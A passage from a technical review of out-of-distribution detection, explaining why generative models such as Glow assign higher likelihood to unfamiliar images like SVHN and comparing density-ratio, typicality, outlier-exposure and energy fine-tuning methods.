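One early explanation was the volume term. In Glow, SVHN had slightly lower latent-space densities than CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but its volume terms were large enough to outweigh this difference. However, a version of Glow with the same volume term for every input still gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

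Nalisnick and colleagues then approximated the log-density by a quadratic around a point x₀. If both datasets have their mean at x₀, the average log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 is roughly

½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

H contains the second derivatives of the log-density at x₀, which describe its curvature. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. For the constant-volume Glow, the calculation uses only the variance of each pixel, and the curvature is negative whatever the network's weights. The dataset with less variance should therefore get the higher likelihood. Summed over pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

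A one-dimensional case shows the same effect. Suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution and the model has learned it perfectly. The training data have an average log-density of −1.419 under the model. Data centred on zero with a variance of 0.25 average −1.044, because they stay closer to the peak.

If this account is right, shrinking the variance of the images should raise their likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

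Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that the variances of individual pixels don't capture how pixels vary together. A ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same centre as the doughnut and less variance in every direction, but the two don't overlap. They found that a flat boundary completely separates MNIST from FashionMNIST, and that a network with only three hidden units distinguished SVHN from CIFAR-10 images, with accuracies of 99.1% and 95.6% respectively.

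A single normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, fitted to CIFAR-10, separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.0. The quadratic formula is exact for a normal distribution, so the covariances can reverse its prediction. Two flows built from dense rather than convolutional layers also reached 1.0. On FashionMNIST, a small dense flow had an AUROC of 0.918 against MNIST. A much larger one reached only 0.735, although it gave held-out clothing images a far higher likelihood than the small one did. A third dense flow was no better than chance.

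### Simple images have low entropy

The entropy of a distribution is the average of minus its own log-density, so it is low when the data concentrate in a small region. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model p is

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

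where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Training on a distribution P reduces KL(P‖p), but no amount of training changes the entropy of either dataset. House numbers look simpler than photographs and so probably have lower entropy, which could give them a higher average likelihood even under a perfect model. In the one-dimensional case, the entropies are 1.419 for the training data and 0.726 for the narrower data. The divergence of the narrower data from the model is 0.318, less than the 0.693 difference in entropy.

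A model can give unfamiliar inputs a higher log-likelihood on average and still rank most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to calculate a minimum share of pairs ranked incorrectly. If the log-likelihood of a random unfamiliar input exceeds that of a random familiar one by μ on average, with standard deviation σ, at least 1 − σ²/μ² of the pairs are in the wrong order. When μ is five times σ, this minimum is 96%.

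An identity holds whatever causes the gap, so how much of the gap comes from entropy is still an open question. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments on this, and entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also concede that if no image could belong to both datasets, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. Real models don't do this, so poor fit may be part of the problem.

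Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding random noise to SVHN images, which they then scored with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the usual 256 levels, too faint to hide a digit. The ranking therefore depends much more on fine texture than on what the picture shows. But noise also makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of local pixel patterns.

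Unfamiliar images aren't labeled when a detector is in use, so Kim and Yoon built one that adds noise to every image. The less similar an image is to its closest match in the training set, the more noise the detector adds. It measures similarity using features from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. A flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image. In a variant, the flow receives only the noise. The table gives AUROCs for five of their ten dataset pairs.

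| Familiar / unfamiliar | Plain likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

Similarity alone did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs. Nearly all of the detection therefore comes from the pretrained features, and the flow mostly measures how much noise the method added. Kim and Yoon do not claim that the full method beats similarity alone.

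Their flow in the last row, ResFlow, uses invertible residual blocks instead of coupling layers. Its plain likelihood reached 0.880 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where Kirichenko and colleagues measured 0.133 for Glow. The images were prepared somewhat differently, but a gap this large suggests that the architecture matters and that the entropy of the datasets, which doesn't depend on the model, isn't the whole explanation.

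### Flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers. Each layer adds a shift to some of the pixels and multiplies the result by a scale. A larger scale raises the likelihood through the volume term, but it also magnifies the shifted values, which pushes z away from the dense centre of the latent distribution. A large scale therefore increases the overall likelihood only if the shift almost cancels the pixel's value, which requires the layer to predict that pixel accurately from the pixels it leaves unchanged.

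In many of RealNVP's layers, the visible and hidden pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether it belongs to a shoe or a digit. A RealNVP trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits accurately, and its scales were largest on plain backgrounds and patches of one colour. This would explain why smooth images receive such high likelihoods.

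Hiding a whole half of the image at a time did not stop this, because the early layers encoded information about one half in the other half and later layers decoded it. A narrow bottleneck inside the coupling layers worked better because it kept the layers from simply copying pixels. With the bottleneck, RealNVP gave FashionMNIST a higher likelihood than MNIST, but it still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

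Flows can represent a density that ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two clearly. But it then gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the correction did not extend to other unfamiliar images.

The training objective provably does not prevent a generative model from rating unfamiliar inputs as more likely. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of other inputs, there is another density with the same value at every training input and arbitrarily high values at the others. This is similar to how a classifier can add the same amount to all its logits for an input without changing its class probabilities, except that a density model has to take the extra probability from somewhere else.

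The same flow did much better on features than on pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through an EfficientNet classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fitted RealNVP to its 1,792 features. The AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

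The best-supported explanation for why flows with coupling layers rate unfamiliar images as more likely is that they learn local pixel patterns. Coupling layers are not necessary for this failure, since ResFlow has none and still gets an AUROC of only 0.026 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Other convolutional models may learn similar patterns by other means.

### Small errors in almost empty regions

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these high ratings to errors in the models. They reject the idea behind typicality tests, that the house numbers in SVHN might truly have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution. They argue that sampling from that distribution would never produce a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero and a perfect model would detect SVHN perfectly. They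 acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

Their worked example shows how small the error can be. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly, each gets a probability of one in a million, while each familiar image gets 0.99 in a million. The model then rates every unfamiliar image as more likely than every familiar one. But 99% of its samples are still familiar, and its average log-likelihood on familiar images drops by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 unfamiliar images, misplacing 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the drop is 0.0001. Sample quality and held-out likelihood, the usual checks on a generative model, would barely change.

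This explanation can account for the measured gap of 10⁹⁹⁴ because such large ratios are easy to reach in high dimensions. A region that is a little under half as wide as another in each of 3,072 dimensions has about 10⁹⁹⁴ times less volume. If a model put only a thousandth of its probability in the smaller region and the rest in the larger one, the density would still be about 10⁹⁹¹ times higher in the smaller region.

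Maximum likelihood also encourages this kind of mistake. It penalizes a model infinitely for giving real data zero density but only slightly for leaving some density where no data occur, so models tend to spread their density too widely. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which values near zero are highly atypical of the data, yet the best-fitting normal curve has its mean at about zero and so gives those values the highest density.

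### Dense regions with little volume

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains why the reversal favours simple images. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region can have very high density and still produce almost no samples if its volume is small enough.

They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model made of two normal distributions. The familiar data form a pancake, wide in two directions and thin in the third, and the unfamiliar data form a needle, wide in one direction and thin in two. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.0001 in the thin ones, and only one in a thousand of the model's samples comes from the needle, the needle's peak density is still about ten times the pancake's.

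The local intrinsic dimension of an input is the number of directions in which it can change while staying among likely inputs. It is two in a pancake-shaped region and one in a needle-shaped region. Simple images have fewer ways to vary, so their dimension is lower. When unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones, a model can assign them a higher density and still rarely generate them, because the region they occupy holds only a small share of the total probability.

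Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than images it generated itself, which fits this account well. They found similar reversals in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. A detector that accepted an input as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension were high matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same models.

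This is largely the entropy account in geometric terms, since concentrating a distribution along fewer directions lowers its entropy. It also explains why the model's samples look normal, but not why the narrow, high-density region contains images of house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues point to local pixel patterns to explain that.

### A single latent cluster

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) suspect that the latent distribution, or prior, is responsible for the high likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs. The usual prior is one normal distribution, while the data may form separate clusters, such as shoes, bags and shirts. A continuous invertible function cannot split one normal distribution into fully separate clusters, so some density remains in the gaps between them.

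The effect is clear in a two-dimensional experiment, in which a flow was trained on two clusters and tested on points midway between them. With the usual prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar inputs and −4.87 for the midway points. With a two-mode prior, the average for the midway points fell to −40.11.

A two-component prior made MNIST much less likely under image models trained on trousers and trainers. But one kind of garment should need only one component, and models trained on trousers alone with a single-component prior still gave MNIST a much higher likelihood than the two-component models did. For CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi had to restrict training to one cluster of similar images from each of two classes, and even then the two-component prior helped Glow very little. A mismatched prior may add to the problem, but it probably isn't the main cause.

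### Why tables of measurements rarely show it

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, in which each input is a row of measurements. Its likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other detectors. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5.

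They count a result as counterintuitive only if most rivals beat the flow and each of those does so by a clear margin. No dataset met this definition. The definition is lenient towards the flow, because a single rival that is barely ahead is enough to rule a result out. It is more convincing that no rival beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and under their assumptions a disadvantage in entropy can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. This supports their explanation, but the ranking was still reversed at 30 components, so dimension cannot fully explain the failure. The flow in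 this experiment used dense layers, so the result also counts against the suggestion that dense layers are enough to prevent the failure.

The other difference they identify is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is only about 11, or 0.4% of its 3,072 dimensions. For the tabular datasets they list, the share is between 39% and 81%. Flows also did well on features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and text, beating all the deep rivals on nine of ten datasets. Some of those scores were still poor, such as 0.584 on features from SVHN. Using features instead of pixels seems to stop the reversal, but it doesn't guarantee useful detection.

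### What carries over to a classifier

A classifier's implied density avoids one of these causes. Its training does not reward predicting a pixel from its neighbours, so an image does not automatically get a higher density for having a plain background. This is consistent with the energy score doing far better than Glow's likelihood at telling SVHN from CIFAR-10. But because the classifier ignores detail, it cannot tell a cat from the airplane that Li and colleagues imagine, while a good model of the pixels might.

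The entropy identity holds for any normalised density, including the one a classifier implies over images. It is informative for a well-fitted flow because training has made the flow's divergence from the familiar data small. The classifier was never fitted to the input distribution, so its implied density may diverge greatly from both the familiar and the unfamiliar data, and the difference in their entropies no longer predicts which dataset will score higher.

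Estimation error also affects the density implied by a classifier, and more seriously than it affects a flow. A flow that puts too much density in one place must put less elsewhere, even if the reduction is tiny. A classifier can add the same amount to all of an input's logits, which changes the implied density there but leaves the class probabilities the same, so its training loss doesn't penalize misplaced density at all.

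The failure of flows is therefore weak evidence that the energy score will rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones, but a much stronger reason not to assume that a more accurate implied density would improve the score. Training a classifier to model its input pixels would reward it for predicting fine texture, which is what caused the flows to fail.

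## What even an exact density cannot decide

Even the exact density of the training data would not settle which inputs are unfamiliar. A better model would therefore not be enough, although some of the explanations in the previous section trace the problem to the model, which learns local pixel patterns or puts too much density in an almost empty region. The exact density's ranking of inputs depends on the units and file format used to record them, and it contains no information about the inputs that a detector is supposed to catch. Comparing the density of familiar inputs with a density for unfamiliar ones solves both problems, but someone has to choose the second density.

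### The same data in different coordinates

Suppose the road camera records the average brightness b of each frame, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary frames have the density p(b) = 2b, so darker frames are rarer. If the system flags the 5% of ordinary frames with the lowest density, it flags those with b below about 0.22.

Another manufacturer stores the fourth power of the brightness, z = b⁴. This loses no information, because b can be computed from z. But the density of ordinary frames becomes 1/(2b²), which falls as brightness increases, so the same 5% rule flags frames brighter than about 0.97. The two systems therefore flag opposite ends of the brightness scale, even though both use the exact density.

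The change-of-variables formula, which flows also rely on, explains the difference. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The density falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where f squeezes them together. In the example, the derivative of b⁴ is 4b³, and 2b/(4b³) = 1/(2b²).

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this effect can remove every difference in density. Storing z = b² would give every frame a density of 2b / 2b = 1, so no density threshold could separate frames. The density is uniform because b² is the share of ordinary frames darker than b, and replacing a measurement with its rank always produces a uniform distribution. For inputs with many coordinates, the same construction replaces each coordinate with its rank among inputs that share the earlier coordinates.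 Under weak assumptions, this turns any distribution into a uniform one without losing information.

An encoding can also produce any ranking of inputs by density. For any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive constant, stretching a single coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point makes the exact density in the new encoding equal s(x). The shift freedom similarly lets a classifier imply any positive density without changing its predictions, but here the data distribution is fixed and exactly known.

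Requiring a particular final distribution, such as the standard normal that flows map images to, does not give an image's position in it a fixed meaning either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that preserves the overall distribution but exchanges the densities of any two chosen points. They first make the distribution uniform. Then they rotate a region around the two points so that the points swap places, with the rotation fading to nothing at the region's edge. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform. Finally, they undo the first step, which restores the original distribution.

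They propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should reach the same result under any continuous invertible change of encoding. Density thresholds violate this principle. The argument for it is an analogy with classification. A picture of a bicycle still shows a bicycle after a program converts it to another format, and a perfect classifier for the original format can classify the new one perfectly if we first convert the picture back. Similarly, whether the bicycle is unusual should not depend on the format.

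Density can give odd results even with ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but they have the same density as the black ones, because the black pixels are about a thousand times more common and spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger. A density threshold flags only the dark grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

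Exact probabilities of discrete inputs avoid the change-of-variables formula, because relabelling an input does not change its probability, but the choice of categories causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives any dog breed a probability 100 times lower than any cat breed. Every dog would look far more unusual than every cat, which would not help someone who wants to detect other animals.

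### Coordinates as prior knowledge

One reply is that real encodings are not as arbitrary as storing brightness as a fourth power. People choose an encoding because nearby values tend to mean similar things, and we can use that choice to judge what should count as unusual. Experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues support this reply, since their flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better on a pretrained classifier's features than on pixels.

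Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely design input features to defeat density methods, and they recommend making prior knowledge explicit. But they reject the assumption that the default encoding is neutral. Camera sensors, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling all affect the density, though their designers had other purposes in mind. They also show that a representation containing only meaningful, high-level variables can still give any ranking by density, because one can stretch those variables too.

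The reply therefore justifies using a density in well-chosen coordinates, but it also means that much of the detection comes from choosing them. A more accurate density in poor coordinates would not help.

A stronger objection to the coordinate argument is that unfamiliar inputs may have a density of exactly zero under the training distribution. Their density would then stay zero after any smooth invertible change of encoding, because dividing zero by a positive number gives zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath make this assumption about house numbers and CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere, and note that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make it so. Practical density models also spread some probability over the whole input space, so a monitor has to rank small positive values even if the true densities are zero.

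### The typical set

Another proposed repair is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as unusually low. The idea comes from how high-dimensional distributions concentrate. In a normal distribution centred on a plain grey picture, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values, the density is highest at the grey picture itself. But the volume at distance r from the centre grows like r^(d−1), which outweighs the fall in density until r is about σ√d. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell at that distance.

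For a 32-by-32 colour picture, d is 3,072, so the shell is about 55σ from the centre. The grey picture at the centre has about exp(d/2), or 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density of an ordinary sample, but sampling would practically never produce a picture like it.

The typical set generalises the shell to other distributions. It contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is within some small amount ε of its average, the entropy. For the normal distribution, the condition is

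½ |d − ‖x − μ‖²/σ²| ≤ ε

where μ is the grey picture. The definition also applies to a batch of inputs, using the batch's average of −log p(x).

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that this might explain why a model gives house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them. Their test estimates the entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training set. To set a threshold, it draws random batches from held-out familiar images, measures how far each batch's average is from that estimate, and takes the 99th percentile of these distances. It then flags any new batch whose average is further from the estimate than the threshold, in either direction.

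The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when every image in the batch was unfamiliar. The test also flagged between 1% and 5% of familiar batches.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
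| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging over M images shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M, so a modest difference in average likelihood becomes clear. With a single image, the test is just a pair of thresholds on that image's likelihood. The results for pairs of images suggest that it would miss most unfamiliar images, so it is better suited to detecting a change in a stream than to flagging individual images.

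Even with large batches, the test fails when the likelihoods of the shifted data match those of the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of held-out CelebA images, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also have flagged the held-out CelebA images. Nalisnick and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods.

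Typicality also depends on coordinates, because it depends on the density. After inputs are mapped to a uniform distribution, they all have the same density, so they all count as typical.

The normal distribution shows a related problem. If every pixel value in a slightly lighter grey picture is exactly σ above the centre, the picture's distance from the centre is σ√d, so the typicality test accepts it. Yet the noise would essentially never brighten every pixel by the same amount. A test of average brightness would reject this picture, because its average is about 55 standard deviations from the mean, but would accept the plain grey one. Li and colleagues argue that the choice between such features is subjective. The definition based on density doesn't settle the choice, because that density again depends on the encoding.

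### The best test compares two densities

Suppose an engineer knows the density of familiar inputs, p_in(x), and also that of the unfamiliar ones, p_out(x). The density ratio is

r(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x)

This is the best detection score, as dividing the input space into tiny cells shows. Accepting a cell lets through its share of the familiar inputs and its share of the unfamiliar ones. Accepting the cells with the highest ratio of familiar share to unfamiliar share first, and stopping at 95% of familiar inputs, lets through the fewest unfamiliar inputs. Any other choice that accepts 95% replaces some of these cells with cells of lower ratio, so it lets through more unfamiliar inputs. Neyman and Pearson published this result in 1933.

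The order in which to take the cells is the same for every acceptance rate, so the ratio gives the lowest possible FPR95 and the highest possible AUROC. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, Bayes' theorem also gives the probability that an input is familiar:

q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

This probability rises with r(x), so ranking inputs by either gives the same order. Making unfamiliar inputs more or less common changes the probability but not the order.

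The ratio does not depend on coordinates. A change of encoding divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

A density threshold is the special case in which p_out is constant, so it is the best possible test if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the chosen coordinates. This is why changing the coordinates changes the result. In the brightness example, a density threshold on b is the best test if unfamiliar frames are equally likely to have any brightness, while a threshold on the density of b⁴ is best if unfamiliar frames are mostly bright, with brightness density 4b³.

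A uniform distribution over pixel values produces coloured static. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that learning to tell photographs from static is unlikely to teach a detector much about other photographs. They trained a network that separated CIFAR-10 from static perfectly, but its AUROC on seven other kinds of unfamiliar images averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The likelihood from a PixelCNN averaged 0.57. Ideal versions of the two methods would rank inputs in the same order, but the comparison with static is too easy for either to learn much about real images from it.

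### A better model can detect worse

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows what is lost by using only p_in. Familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow N(2, 1). The exact density of familiar inputs depends only on the distance from zero, so it ranks −2 and 2 as equally unusual. The ratio is

r(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 2)²/2) = exp(2 − 2x)

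At x = −2 the ratio is about 403, so the input is almost certainly familiar. At x = 2 it is about 0.14, so the input is probably unfamiliar.

Let A be a random familiar input and B a random unfamiliar one. The ratio ranks them correctly when B > A. Since B − A has mean 2 and variance 2, this happens with probability Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The density ranks them correctly when |B| > |A|, which means that (B − A)(B + A) is positive. Both factors have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The product is positive if both are positive or both are negative, which gives

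0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

The exact density therefore has an AUROC of 0.855, and the best possible score has 0.921.

A wrong model can do better than the exact one. Suppose the engineer fits N(m, 1) to the familiar inputs. The best fit is m = 0. With m = −1, the model fits worse but has an AUROC of about 0.919, and as m goes to minus infinity the AUROC approaches the optimum of 0.921. A model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they are, which is the correct order here. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred at −2 instead, the model with m = −1 would do no better than guessing. The exact model would still score 0.855, because it does equally well in either direction, but it cannot exploit knowledge of the direction.

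Li and colleagues found similar effects in real networks. They fitted a normal distribution to each class's features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. This is the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The model's fit to familiar images worsened as they did this, but it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

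They also trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the poorest fit were poor detectors. As the fit improved, detection got better at first but eventually got worse again.

A Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator trained on ImageNet, detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on Textures. The score was the model's error in removing noise from an image, and the model often restored noisy textures accurately without having trained on them.

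These experiments show that fitting a density model more closely to familiar data can improve or worsen detection, depending on the unfamiliar data, as in the one-dimensional example.

### Likelihood ratios and compression

If the alternative distribution is unknown, one can still guess at it. In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed training one generative model on the data and another on copies with some pixels changed at random. The copies keep much of the background but lose some of the detail. Dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should cancel whatever the models have in common, such as assigning higher likelihood to plain areas.

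The method's density ratio assumes that unfamiliar inputs resemble damaged copies of familiar ones, which does not describe the house numbers in SVHN very well. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the published code on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pixels changed, and got an AUROC of 0.126 against SVHN, where the original paper reported 0.931. They used the published settings, so the large difference suggests that the method is at least fragile. Over the same seven kinds of unfamiliar images as before, the ratio's AUROC averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the plain likelihood.

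Serrà and colleagues (2020) used a general-purpose image compressor instead of a second generative model. A compressor that stores an image in L bits in effect assigns it a probability of about 2^(−L), because designers have to give short codes to the inputs they expect to be common. Adding L log 2 to the log-likelihood therefore gives the log of the ratio between the model's likelihood and the compressor's implied probability. Generative models tend to favour simple images, but these images also compress well, so the correction removes some of their advantage. The ratio is the best test only if unfamiliar inputs follow the distribution that the compressor implies.

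Le Lan and Dinh prefer density ratios to plain densities because a ratio makes the assumption about how anomalies are distributed explicit, but they acknowledge that every ratio requires guessing that distribution. They also cite Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's result that no test can beat chance against an unspecified alternative.

### Learning the ratio from example outliers

A detector can learn the ratio without modelling either density. The developers collect outliers, which are example inputs unlike the training data, and train a network to output the probability g(x) that an input is familiar. With equal weight on the two sets, the average cross-entropy loss at a given x is proportional to

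−q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g)

where q is the true probability q(x). The derivative is zero when g = q. The ideal network therefore outputs q(x), which ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains the classifier itself. It adds a loss term that pushes the class probabilities towards 1/K each on the outliers, where K is the number of classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that, with equal weight on the two sets, the ideal classifier outputs

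q(x) p(k | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where p(k | x) is the correct class probability for a familiar input. The maximum softmax probability then mixes the density ratio with label uncertainty.

This mixture can put inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the road classifier, which has three classes, is given a picture that has a 50% chance of being an outlier and, if it isn't one, a 90% chance of being a pedestrian. Its top probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5/3 ≈ 0.62. A picture that is certainly familiar, but equally likely to be a car or a truck, has a top probability of 0.5, so the detector would rank it as more suspicious.

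### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues used outliers to train the energy score directly. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ [ average over familiar inputs of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))² ]

The loss penalises a familiar input if its energy is above the margin m_in, and an outlier if its energy is below the margin m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, and the weight λ was 0.1.

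For example, the road frame with logits (5, 1, 0) has an energy of about −5.02. With these margins, its penalty would be (−5.02 + 23)² ≈ 323 as a familiar frame, before multiplying by λ, and almost zero as an outlier. Training can lower the frame's energy without affecting the cross-entropy by adding the same positive constant to all its logits.

The researchers took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network from their other experiments for ten passes through the data, in about six minutes on one GPU. The average FPR95 on the six unfamiliar sets fell from 33.01 to 3.32, compared with 8.53 for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the figures were 47.55 for energy fine-tuning and 58.10 for outlier exposure. Classification accuracy barely changed. These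 results come from a single fine-tuning run.

Fine-tuning does not make the implied density match the density of the data. Between the margins, the average energy penalty at x is proportional to

q (E − m_in)² + (1 − q)(m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best energy:

E*(x) = q(x) m_in + (1 − q(x)) m_out

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this is also the optimum of the full loss, because the network can shift all its logits equally to reach any energy without changing its class probabilities. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the best energy is −5 − 18q(x), which is −23 for an input that is certainly familiar and −14 for one with an even chance of being familiar. The energy score therefore ranks inputs by the density ratio between the training data and the chosen outliers. Two familiar inputs that are both nothing like the outliers get nearly the same energy, even if one is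 a million times rarer than the other.

If the methods learn similar quantities, their results should be similar under equal conditions. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared them using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. They fine-tuned the energy model for ten passes and trained the other models in full. The table gives FPR95, and the average covers seven kinds of unfamiliar images not used in training.

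| Method | Average | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 53.01 | 47.87 | 76.00 | 60.43 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.59 | 10.39 | 0.15 | 65.60 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.20 | 9.58 | 0.45 | 54.05 |
| Separate familiar-or-outlier network | 23.49 | 6.21 | 8.68 | 83.79 |

All three methods that train on outliers greatly improve the average, but energy fine-tuning no longer outperforms outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning does worse than the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, and the separate network, which uses no class labels, does worse still. Both methods learn the ratio against OpenImages, but detecting CIFAR-100 requires the ratio against CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure also uses label uncertainty, which still gives some evidence when the training outliers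 differ from those in the test.

Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a related difficulty in networks that label every pixel of a road scene. When they pasted objects from other photographs into street scenes as outliers, the original network assigned the pasted pixels to some road classes much more often than to others. Their version of the energy loss gives more weight to outliers that resemble the classes assigned most often, which amounts to choosing a different p_out. They report better detection than with the original loss.

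### The costs of training on outliers

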